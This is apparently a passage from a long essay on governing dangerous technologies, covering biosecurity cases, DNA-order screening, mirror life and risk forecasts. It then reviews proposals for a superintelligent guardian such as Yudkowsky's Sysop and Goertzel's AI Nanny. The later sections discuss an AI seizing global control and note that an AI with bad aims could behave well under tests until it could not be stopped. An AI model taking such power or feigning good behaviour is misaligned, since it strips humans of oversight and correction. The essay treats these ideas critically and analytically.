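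Negotiators tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations and expose the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. The treaty has still had some value. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, so a violator can't gain the public prestige that nuclear weapons confer.

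A treaty between states also gives little protection against individuals. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory. Congress responded by tightening controls on who may possess dangerous germs, though the FBI's suspect had worked with anthrax legitimately for years.

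### Fifteen years of argument over engineered flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The NIH funded both projects, and no federal policy required a special review before they began. Virologists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give a microbe new abilities. Supporters hoped the experiments would show which natural strains to watch, while critics feared a laboratory accident.

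A federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to withhold some details from two flu papers, but it changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of research for about a year. The first federal rules on it came out in 2012 too, after the experiments they might have stopped.

In 2014, federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS from October of that year until December 2017. A review panel then took over, but funding agencies chose which projects to send it and sent very few. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended the most dangerous federally funded work and called for a replacement policy within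 120 days.

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of making a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making the microbe spread more easily and making a vaccine less effective against it. Earlier rules depended heavily on lists of named microbes, which could not cover a new one.

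Researchers must first judge whether their own projects might fall under the ban. An independent body reviews those that might, and can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders reported no such risk. A false report can cost an institution its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Research agencies had until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions, and the 2025 suspension continues in the meantime. Laboratories funded entirely by private money fall outside the ban, and the U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law.

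Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the ban and noted in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The ban came fifteen years after they had done that work, and after four earlier sets of rules.

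The delay might have been harmless, since nobody has linked an outbreak to the H5N1 experiments. Officials knew roughly what the risks and benefits were. Most of the delay came from their disagreement over how to weigh them, and each administration revised the last one's answer.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. He said he had wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had simpler ways to stop a father from passing on the virus. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo but specified no serious penalty. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit had called starting such a pregnancy irresponsible.

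He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised a public alarm. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had forged the ethical approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommended a registry of gene-editing trials and a way for people to report violations confidentially.

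No one is known to have repeated the experiment after He's arrest, which suggests that strong condemnation and a prison term can deter people. In 2025, however, American start-ups were still raising funds to study embryo editing, while professional and industry groups called for a ten-year international moratorium. Late enforcement also mattered less than usual in He's case because any harm was confined to three children. If he had released a contagious germ, the trial would have come too late to protect anyone.

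He was caught because he wanted credit and announced what he had done. Someone who wanted to cause harm, or whose employer paid for silence, would have had no reason to announce it.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from companies instead of making it themselves. Before filling an order, a company can check whether the requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous germ and whether the customer is a legitimate researcher, which gives it a chance to stop dangerous orders.

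Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before any government required it. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017. The consortium long estimated that its members held about 80 percent of the world market. Even perfect screening by members would stop a careless buyer who picks a company at random about 80 percent of the time, and it would not stop an informed buyer, who will order from a company outside the consortium.

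Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. A legal requirement to screen would remove this advantage.

The legal basis for nucleic acid screening in the United States has shifted repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revised version in 2023, which an order from President Joe Biden made a condition of federal funding. Under the framework published in April 2024, researchers who took federal life-science money had to buy DNA, RNA and the desktop machines that make them from suppliers that screened orders. The framework affected suppliers only through these customers, so a buyer with no federal grant could use a supplier that did not screen. Trump's May 2025 order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for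 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the federal page on the rules, tells readers to wait for a new version.

Critics had found weaknesses in the 2024 rules as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the group asked for outside assessors to test how screening performs under pressure. Such tests are justified because MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, once sent 38 suppliers orders that screening should have caught, and 36 of them shipped the material.

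The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which cannot take effect until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the United States.

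Screening DNA synthesis orders has wide support, including from many of the companies that would pay for it, and the technology already exists. Its weaknesses come mostly from a lack of legal authority. Screening may also become less effective over time, because a laboratory with its own desktop synthesis machine does not need to order DNA from anyone. Rules for those machines would have to be built in before the machines become common.

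### Stopping before the capability exists

Mirror life is the clearest case of scientists trying to prevent a dangerous technology before anyone can build it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. A laboratory might eventually make one, but evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works by small steps and would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once.

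*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors, from nine countries, included biologists who had long hoped to make them, and most of the 38 had initially doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not fight off a mirror infection. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

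The mirror bacterium is the closest biology has come to gray goo. It would still need food, and much natural food would have the wrong handedness, but the authors expected it to find enough in many environments.

They also doubted two of the safeguards that nanotechnologists favored. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical absent from nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the dependence, and other people could remove it on purpose. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could spread defenses through the whole living world fast enough. A shield as extensive as the one Drexler imagined would be designed for this problem, but none exists. The researchers therefore called for prevention, asking funders to refuse work aimed at mirror bacteria and seeking to block certain key components. They wanted to leave alone ordinary research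 on single mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that a letter in *Science* raised the dangers of mirror biology in 1992. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe still went on to support work toward it, including a $4 million American grant in 2019 to a team that aimed to build mirror cells safely. The warning that changed minds came thirty-two years after the letter, once building mirror cells had begun to look achievable.

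Institutions moved much faster after that. In February 2025 participants at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would be safe. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that summer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who co-wrote the warning, recalled in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that the group had hoped for a fatal flaw in its reasoning but "could not find one". In November the funder Renaissance Philanthropy published its reasons for refusing to support work toward mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium that year.

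Other international bodies followed in 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concluded that catastrophic harm was plausible and the benefits were few. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to agree on limits well before anyone could build such an organism. The American policy of July 2026 bars agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

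Giving up mirror life has been relatively easy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists began to warn about them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and most experts see little use for one. The strongest commercial argument for mirror bacteria, that they could produce mirror drugs, is weak because WHO expects chemists to be able to make enough of those molecules directly.

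The remaining disagreement is over how early to stop. A mirror ribosome would let researchers make mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. Some scientists want to forbid it. Others want to use it to make drugs in a test tube. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, said he could accept that use if nobody ever put a mirror ribosome into a cell. A National Academies workshop found that significant evidence needed to judge the threat is missing and that opinions differ. Fady thinks modest experiments could test whether immune systems would notice mirror molecules, without bringing anyone closer to a mirror bacterium.

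People who want to cause harm are a separate problem. A letter in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that deliberation among legitimate researchers does not stop someone who wants to release a mirror organism. RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues describe other possible motives in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026). Some scientists may think the warnings are wrong, and some governments may imagine a weapon they could control. Those who co-wrote the original warning told Ireland that they did not believe anyone was trying to make mirror bacteria, but Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

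The strategy Kalra and colleagues propose for mirror life also challenges the usual idea of incremental oversight. Rules that adapt as a technology develops need early warnings and survivable mistakes. For mirror life, they expect few reliable warnings, and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build a mirror organism, even if it suspects someone else is doing so. That promise is credible because a mirror organism would endanger the country that made it. A similar promise about nanotechnological weapons would be much harder to keep, since a country that gave them up might lose a war.

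The commitments on mirror life are less than two years old, and most experts put the capability at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up something within reach. That may change sooner than expected. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by hosts of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, describes a synthetic cell that researchers in Minnesota assembled from nonliving parts earlier that year. The cell could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Its molecules had the same handedness as those in natural cells, and its makers did not claim it was alive. The commentary adds that no binding global ban exists and that funding rules miss most private work.

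### The conditions that made the difference

| Case | Who had to comply | Could outsiders see the work? | Gain from breaking the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | A small research community | Mostly, through publication | A short head start | Researchers complied |
| Soviet biological weapons | A superpower | No | Possible military advantage | Secret program for nearly two decades |
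| Engineered flu | A few specialized laboratories | Mostly, through grants and papers | Scientific results and prestige | Rules came after the work and kept changing |
| Edited embryos | Any capable fertility laboratory | Only after an announcement | Fame | One known violator, then punishment |
| DNA synthesis | A modest number of suppliers, plus owners of desktop machines | Only the supplier sees an order | Lower costs, or a dangerous purchase | Partial and mostly voluntary |
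| Mirror life, from 2024 | A few advanced laboratories | Mostly | Little | Restraint has held so far |

Oversight is easier when fewer people must comply, and Berg could reach most of his field with one letter. Visibility probably matters more. Academic scientists gain from forbidden research mainly by publishing it, which exposes the violation. He Jiankui had the same incentive to publicize his work, which is how the world found out about it. A weapons program can benefit from its results without telling anyone, so it escapes the pressure that made Asilomar work. The Soviet bioweapons program involved tens of thousands of people but stayed mostly hidden for years, because the state that employed them could also punish them for talking.

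Whether oversight works also depends on how quickly officials can make rules compared with how quickly the tools spread. The 2014 pause affected a handful of expensive laboratories, so officials had time to argue. DNA-making machines are getting cheaper, and a rule that takes ten years to settle may take effect after thousands of them are in use.

More intelligence would have helped with only some of these failures. A better scientific mind might be able to tell whether immune systems can detect mirror bacteria, or which DNA orders are dangerous. But at Sverdlovsk, the Americans had guessed correctly and had no right to inspect. Experts have also recommended mandatory screening of DNA orders, but U.S. lawmakers have not yet required it.

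Nanotechnology is currently in a good position by these standards, because the Ottawa group works in the open and nobody can yet profit from a weapon. If nanofactories could copy themselves, the number of owners might grow quickly and states would have strong reasons for secrecy, which would make conditions more like those of Biopreparat than those of Asilomar.

### What the risk estimates can and cannot tell us

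Estimates of the remaining danger vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that an engineered germ would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3 percent. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.8 percent. The specialists put the chance of human extinction from the same cause at 1 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent.

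The same institute published a more recent and more modest forecast in July 2025. It asked biosecurity and biology experts about any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and their median estimate was 0.3 percent per year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance would be about 3 percent over a decade and 14 percent over fifty years. (The experts expected advances in AI to raise it.)

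None of these forecasts has a long track record. More than fifty years of genetic engineering have passed without a confirmed engineered pandemic, but that is only weak evidence that oversight is good. Suppose good oversight keeps the yearly risk at 0.1 percent. The chance of fifty years without an engineered pandemic is then 95 percent. If oversight is worse and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the chance is still about 61 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 61 percent confident that oversight is good. Fifty years without an engineered pandemic are good evidence only against a yearly risk of roughly 6 percent or more.

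The record may also include a deadly accident. In 1977 a flu strain spread around the world that was nearly identical to one from the early 1950s, although flu viruses normally change every year. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and a common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people. The origin of COVID-19 also remains in dispute. Counting only the 1977 epidemic would give one such event in about fifty years, or 2 percent per year, which is nearly seven times the experts' median. That rate is unreliable because it rests on a single uncertain case, but a count of zero that leaves the case out is unreliable too.

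The past is even less help in judging the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the odds were good or bad.

The past rate also comes from conditions that are disappearing. In 1976 only a small number of trained people could alter a microbe's genes, and almost all of them worked in laboratories that someone else funded and could inspect. Many more people can do it now, with purchased DNA and cheaper machines, and the quiet record since they gained that ability is far shorter than fifty years.

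## What a superintelligent guardian would do, and whether the task needs one

Human institutions have left gaps in their supervision of biotechnology, and supporters of a guardian hoped that one superintelligence could close such gaps for every technology. These supporters disagreed about how much the guardian should control and whether it should ever give up its power.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky called his guardian the Sysop, computer slang for a system operator. He argued about it on the extropian list in March 2000 and described it most fully in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a study of how to design a benevolent AI. There he defined the Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System. He also called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

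A computer's operating system blocks a program from changing a file if the program doesn't have permission. The Sysop would treat physical objects in much the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, a man could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, but he would get an error message if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house.

People would still make most decisions about their own lives. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI would develop nanotechnology by the quickest route, become the Sysop, and offer everyone alive a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People could upload themselves, stay on Earth, or stay while they decided. The Sysop would grant any request, even one to become superintelligent, unless it broke the rules protecting other people. Nobody could kill, take more than a fair share of resources, or upgrade someone without their consent. Nobody could leave the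 system, and he expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth even if it became a refuge for people who rejected advanced technology.

He preferred one Sysop to a collection of independent AIs, each running its own community. If people kept building superintelligences, he thought, they would eventually build an aggressor that destroyed everyone without impregnable defenses, just as someone who keeps turning over cards eventually reaches the ace of spades. If each new AI had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, there would be a better than even chance of at least one aggressor among the first 36. But if communities did have impregnable defenses, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds, and outsiders could do nothing to stop it.

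These arguments are about a world that already contains many superintelligences. They don't show that preventing a nanowar requires control over all the matter in the Solar System. A guardian that looked only for weapons might be enough.

Yudkowsky made no plan for the Sysop to give up its role. In a passage that den Otter quoted in March 2000, he reasoned that it would have to stay more intelligent than the people it upgraded, to keep them from harming others. By December 2001 he was less definite, and told the list that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He wrote that the first friendly superintelligence would judge whether anyone needed a Sysop, and that even its programmers would not get to decide. If unrestricted technology turned out to be harmless, the Sysop might never take power.

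### Bostrom's singleton and Goertzel's nanny

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single global decision-making agency. The Sysop would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. The agency only has to be able to solve the world's major coordination problems. How much people would still decide depends on its form, since the citizens of a world democracy would vote, while people ruled by a machine would have whatever freedom it allowed. The definition doesn't specify whether the agency would ever step down, though one that a rival could easily overthrow would hardly qualify.

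Bostrom's concept of a singleton separates power from intelligence, while the Sysop combines them. He also argued that a patient singleton, alert to catastrophic risks and facing no intelligent opposition, could survive and keep advancing from a fairly low level of ability. If so, humanity is in danger more because it is divided than because it lacks intelligence.

Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote the critical portrait of the extropians, compared two kinds of machine in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). An "AI Buddha" would improve itself without limit, while an "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator that kept the peace and stopped people from creating dangerous technologies. He tentatively preferred the Buddha. In a 2012 essay he developed the Big Brother option into a proposal for an "AI Nanny", meant to delay the Singularity until people understood it better.

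The Nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, but its programming would strongly discourage it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its duties would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its goals. Otherwise, people would run their own affairs, and the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

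Of these proposals, only Goertzel's has a time limit. The Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so people would not get their old authority back. The limit depends entirely on the Nanny's programming, because nobody else would have the power to enforce it.

### Kurzweil's chain of defenses

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a chain in which each dangerous technology provides a defense against the one before it. Nanotechnology would defend against biotechnology, because tiny machines in the bloodstream could destroy engineered germs that the immune system could not. Strong AI, his term for machine intelligence that matches or exceeds our own, would defend against hostile nanotechnology. He saw no comparable defense against hostile strong AI, because a more intelligent opponent can get around any defense a less intelligent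 one builds.

This moves the problem to the end of the chain and makes it harder. A nanomachine that kills viruses has no plans of its own, but a strong AI might, so people would have to trust its aims before relying on its protection. Kurzweil hoped strong AI would reflect the values of the society that built it. He thought gradual progress in an open market offered the best chance of that, so his chain ends with something close to incremental oversight.

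People have been able to engineer germs for decades, but the nanomachines that would destroy them don't exist. For now, people rely on vaccines, drugs and cleaner air, and most of the progress in vaccines and drugs has come from biotechnology itself.

Strong AI might also defend against strong AI. If many AIs had similar ability and most of them behaved well, a hostile one would not have the advantage in intelligence that worried Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's card-turning argument weakens this defense only if a single aggressor can defeat all the others. He admitted that nobody knew whether attack or defense would win once technology reached its limits.

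### Where the shortage lies

In September 2000 the list discussed how much intelligence it would take to protect the world from a nanotechnological disaster. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, answered that the problem seemed to be "one of cooperation (or 'enforcement') rather than raw intelligence". This is a notable concession, because he was the leading advocate of a superintelligent guardian. To see how far his claim holds, we can divide the job of steering dangerous technologies into foreseeing dangers, detecting misuse, designing defenses, reaching agreement and enforcing it.

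People have often been intelligent enough to foresee dangers, as the neglected 1992 warning about mirror biology shows. But scientists still lack evidence about how immune systems would respond to a mirror infection and how well Drexler's machines would work. A superintelligence might choose better experiments and replace some of them with calculation, but it would still need evidence about the physical world.

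Yudkowsky expected that step to be quick. In 2001 he wrote that an AI able to solve protein folding, or how a protein takes its shape, could have nanotechnology about as quickly as commercial laboratories could fill its orders. AI programs have accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins since 2020, but nobody has built an assembler. This doesn't refute him, because predicting natural shapes is easier than designing new machines, but getting from one to the other evidently takes a great deal of laboratory work.

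Detecting misuse depends mostly on access. The Americans who guessed the truth about Sverdlovsk could not enter the plant, and a secret nanotechnology laboratory would be even harder to find. A superintelligence might recognize one from a pattern of purchases and shipments, but only if someone gave it those records or it took them itself.

Greater intelligence would help most with designing defenses, and Drexler's plan for active shields already relied on automated engineers. In biology, though, testing often takes longer than design. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Most of that time went into making the vaccine and testing it in people. A superintelligence might have shortened the trials by predicting side effects, but regulators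 would have needed some reason to believe its predictions.

Agreement is difficult even when everyone understands the danger. A cleverer inspection method that revealed only violations might have eased the American fear that biological weapons inspectors would expose secrets. But rival states would also need to trust one another before they let each other finish a nanotechnological shield, and a superintelligence built by one of them would be unlikely to create that trust.

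Enforcement requires power over the people who refuse to comply, and nobody had that power over the Soviet Union. Against a state with self-copying factories, enforcement would also need speed. If the machines doubled in number every thousand seconds, there would be about 150 times as many after the two hours a committee took to convene. Automatic defenses could respond fast enough, but governments would still have to decide who controlled them.

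| Task | Shortage in the biological case | Shortage in the nanotechnological case | What a superintelligence could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing dangers | Evidence, and attention to early warnings | Experimental results | Better predictions and experiments |
| Detecting misuse | Authority to enter a plant | Information about hidden laboratories | Better searches, if it has the data |
| Designing defenses | Time for testing | Intelligence, then time | A great deal |
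| Reaching agreement | Trust and political will | Trust between rivals | Better methods of inspection |
| Enforcing it | Authority over a great power | Authority and speed | Speed, and possibly overwhelming power |

Only the design of nanotechnological defenses is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence, and a system could design them without ruling anyone. A guardian's distinctive contribution would be in the last two rows, where it could replace agreement with force. Intelligence would help it gain that force, but the world's shortage there is of authority.

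### Could a human network hold the same power?

Alex Bokov, another list member, proposed an EarthWeb instead of a superintelligence. The idea comes from a novel by Marc Stiegler, in which a large network of people pools its judgment through markets and reputations. Bokov granted that a superintelligence could do everything the EarthWeb could and more, but he thought the network would be easier to build and possibly good enough. He also asked why its decisions would be harder to enforce than a superintelligence's. He argued that if engineers could build a "MatterOS" that controlled matter as the Sysop was supposed to, it would carry out anyone's orders.

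Yudkowsky replied that no group of people, least of all the whole planet, was wise enough to hold that much power. He predicted that six billion people would use the first EarthWeb to shout their prejudices. He also thought that any control system people designed would be easy to break into, since programmers could not yet secure the protective barriers in ordinary software, and that a superintelligence would then take it over.

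These are Yudkowsky's best reasons for thinking the task needs a superintelligence, but they apply only to a task as large as the Sysop's. A network of monitors that looked for a few kinds of weapons would have much less power to abuse, although hackers might still defeat it. Samantha Atkins pointed out that an EarthWeb could also include programs that made the fastest and most technical decisions. She asked how Yudkowsky could call a superintelligence "solid" when he had only theory and good intentions behind it.

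### One guardian, or several?

Atkins did not want to rely entirely on AI. If a single guardian fails, nobody is left to correct it, whereas several institutions can catch one another's mistakes.

In a 2004 message to his own mailing list, Yudkowsky answered with a calculation about messengers that have three essential parts, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. One messenger gets through 73 percent of the time, and at least one of two separate messengers gets through 93 percent of the time. A single messenger made by merging the two, with a spare for every part, would get through 97 percent of the time, because it would fail only if both copies of the same part failed.

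The calculation assumes that the spare parts fail independently, but two copies of an AI's goals would contain the same mistake. If each design has a further 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the merged messenger succeeds only 87 percent of the time, while two separately designed messengers succeed 88 percent. But a hostile AI, unlike a failed messenger, may attack the good one. The argument for a single guardian therefore depends less on reliability than on whether one hostile AI could defeat the rest.

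A guardian for the whole Solar System might not be a single mind, because no signal travels faster than light and a message from Earth to Neptune takes about four hours. Eugene Leitl, a list member, raised this problem in the EarthWeb thread, asking what the other parts of the Sysop would do if one part made a decision they rejected, and who would enforce the answer (Leitl 2000).

### Checking its aims

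Leitl mainly complained that Yudkowsky could not show how a mind would behave after rewriting itself many times. Leitl wanted proof that each new version would keep the original constraints. Yudkowsky answered irritably that he had no obligation to convince him.

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed some checks. For example, a counter would track the AI's unsupervised improvements to itself. After 50,000, the AI would slow down and call the programmers, and after 51,000 it would suspend itself until they came. The programmers could also test its judgment with half of its mind switched off, or with false information and deliberate errors in its code. If it still chose well under conditions that "would have broken Gandhi", they would have good reason to trust it. Bostrom later observed that an AI with bad aims would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, which makes good test results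 less reassuring.

Outsiders would have even less evidence that the guardian was friendly. Yudkowsky thought an inspector could easily check whether a replicator's instructions were encrypted, as the Foresight guidelines recommended. But he didn't believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and whose requirements a court could verify. He used this to argue against regulation. It is at least as strong an argument against the guardian, because the rest of the world would have to take its builders' word.

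Yudkowsky eventually abandoned this early work, including the Sysop, declaring on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete". *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection, describes him presenting the Sysop to five people at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001 and contrasts that with his later call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

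### Who gave it the right?

Another list member, sayke, called the Sysop a theocracy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody really controls the world around them, and that "maintaining control" just means using the tool most likely to work. He suggested thinking of the Sysop as an operating system instead of an enemy, and den Otter, a Windows 95 user, replied that operating systems could be enemies too.

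Treating the Sysop as a tool avoids the question of who may choose it for everyone else. Atkins asked by what right a small group would develop one behind closed doors. Yudkowsky made a good argument against people who wanted to impose their own safety theories on AI researchers when he wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as someone else says the same thing. That argument also applies to a small institute that plans to build a ruler for the Solar System.

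Dale Carrico, an American scholar of rhetoric, argued that enthusiasts of this kind of futurism treated political questions as technical ones, which suited people who already had power. He thought people should have a say in decisions that affect them. On this view, a guardian would be illegitimate even if it made good decisions, because nobody could vote it out.

In a comment on Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader agreed that advocates of molecular nanotechnology neglected politics, but suspected that Carrico was partly objecting to people who valued democracy for its results and not for its own sake. That is a disagreement about values, and someone who expects extinction without a guardian may put survival ahead of democracy. But defending a guardian on those grounds requires confidence that every accountable alternative would fail. Shortages of authority and trust don't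 establish this, since people have sometimes overcome them.

Goertzel's rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose is a partial answer. It would give people a kind of veto, but the Nanny would have to estimate what they would think if they knew its plans, and they could not overrule a mistaken estimate.

### Waiting for rescue

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Max More worried that the idea of a superintelligent rescuer could turn its believers into "Passive Singularitarians", people who expect the Singularity to save them and so take no responsibility for the future. He compared them with advocates of life extension who neglected diet and exercise because they expected medicine to cure aging in time. Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of this passivity, though he wrote that halting technological progress was essentially impossible.

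Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, criticized that sense of inevitability more directly, complaining that some believers treated resistance to the Singularity as ridiculous and its arrival as a kind of heaven. He wanted more people to have access to information about new technologies so they could help prepare defenses. In biology that advice has limits, because the same information could help an attacker.

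Yudkowsky had made a career of trying to build a superintelligent guardian, but his admirers were more at risk of passively waiting for one. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, recalled often hearing in those years that perhaps nobody except Yudkowsky had the intellect to work out how to make AI friendly. People who believed that had little reason to work on treaties or inspections.

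Atkins thought the passivity could continue after the rescue, because a "Protector" would give people less reason to become wiser. Yudkowsky could reply that the Sysop would let anyone become more intelligent on request. But until someone built it, his plan relied on governments to prevent a nanowar by ordinary means, and people waiting for the Sysop would be less likely to help with that.

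## Whether superintelligence should come first

Someone who doubts that humanity needs a guardian can still want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom argued for that order repeatedly from 2002 on, though he became less sure that it was a reason to develop superintelligence quickly.

### One gamble or two

Bostrom discussed bans on dangerous technologies in a 2002 paper on existential risks. These are risks that threaten extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He argued that a leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but that one leak could be fatal if the banned thing can copy itself in the open. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding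 up those that protect against them. In his view, for example, vaccines should come before engineered germs, and nanotechnological defenses should come before many countries have nanotechnological weapons.

He wanted to speed up superintelligence despite its dangers, which he wrote that people would have to face "at some point no matter what". He argued that having it early would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would leave less time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defense. If that gap carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe per year, a ten-year gap would carry an 18 percent risk and a one-year gap only 2 percent. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was for people who thought uploading was a safer route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would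 make uploading much easier.

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if superintelligence comes first and goes well, people may never have to face the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive the dangers of both technologies. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

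Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 10 percent risk. Humanity then has a 72 percent chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first (0.8 × 0.9) and a 90 percent chance if superintelligence comes first and eliminates the risk from nanotechnology. But building superintelligence carefully takes time, and if rushing to build it first raised its risk above 28 percent, that order would no longer be safer.

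In 2002 Bostrom had some reason to accept that trade. As a basis for discussion, he ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he still preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because he expected a superintelligence to be "less likely to make mistakes, and more likely to recognize when precautions are needed". But he no longer treated speed as an advantage for humanity's long-term survival. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

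These positions are compatible, because people can change the order by delaying nanotechnology instead of rushing AI. Stephen McAleese makes this point in a 2022 report on the timing of AI. Rushing AI leaves researchers less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit of the better order. Delaying the other technologies avoids this problem, but it requires the kind of international restraint that Bostrom doubted in 2002.

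### State risk and step risk

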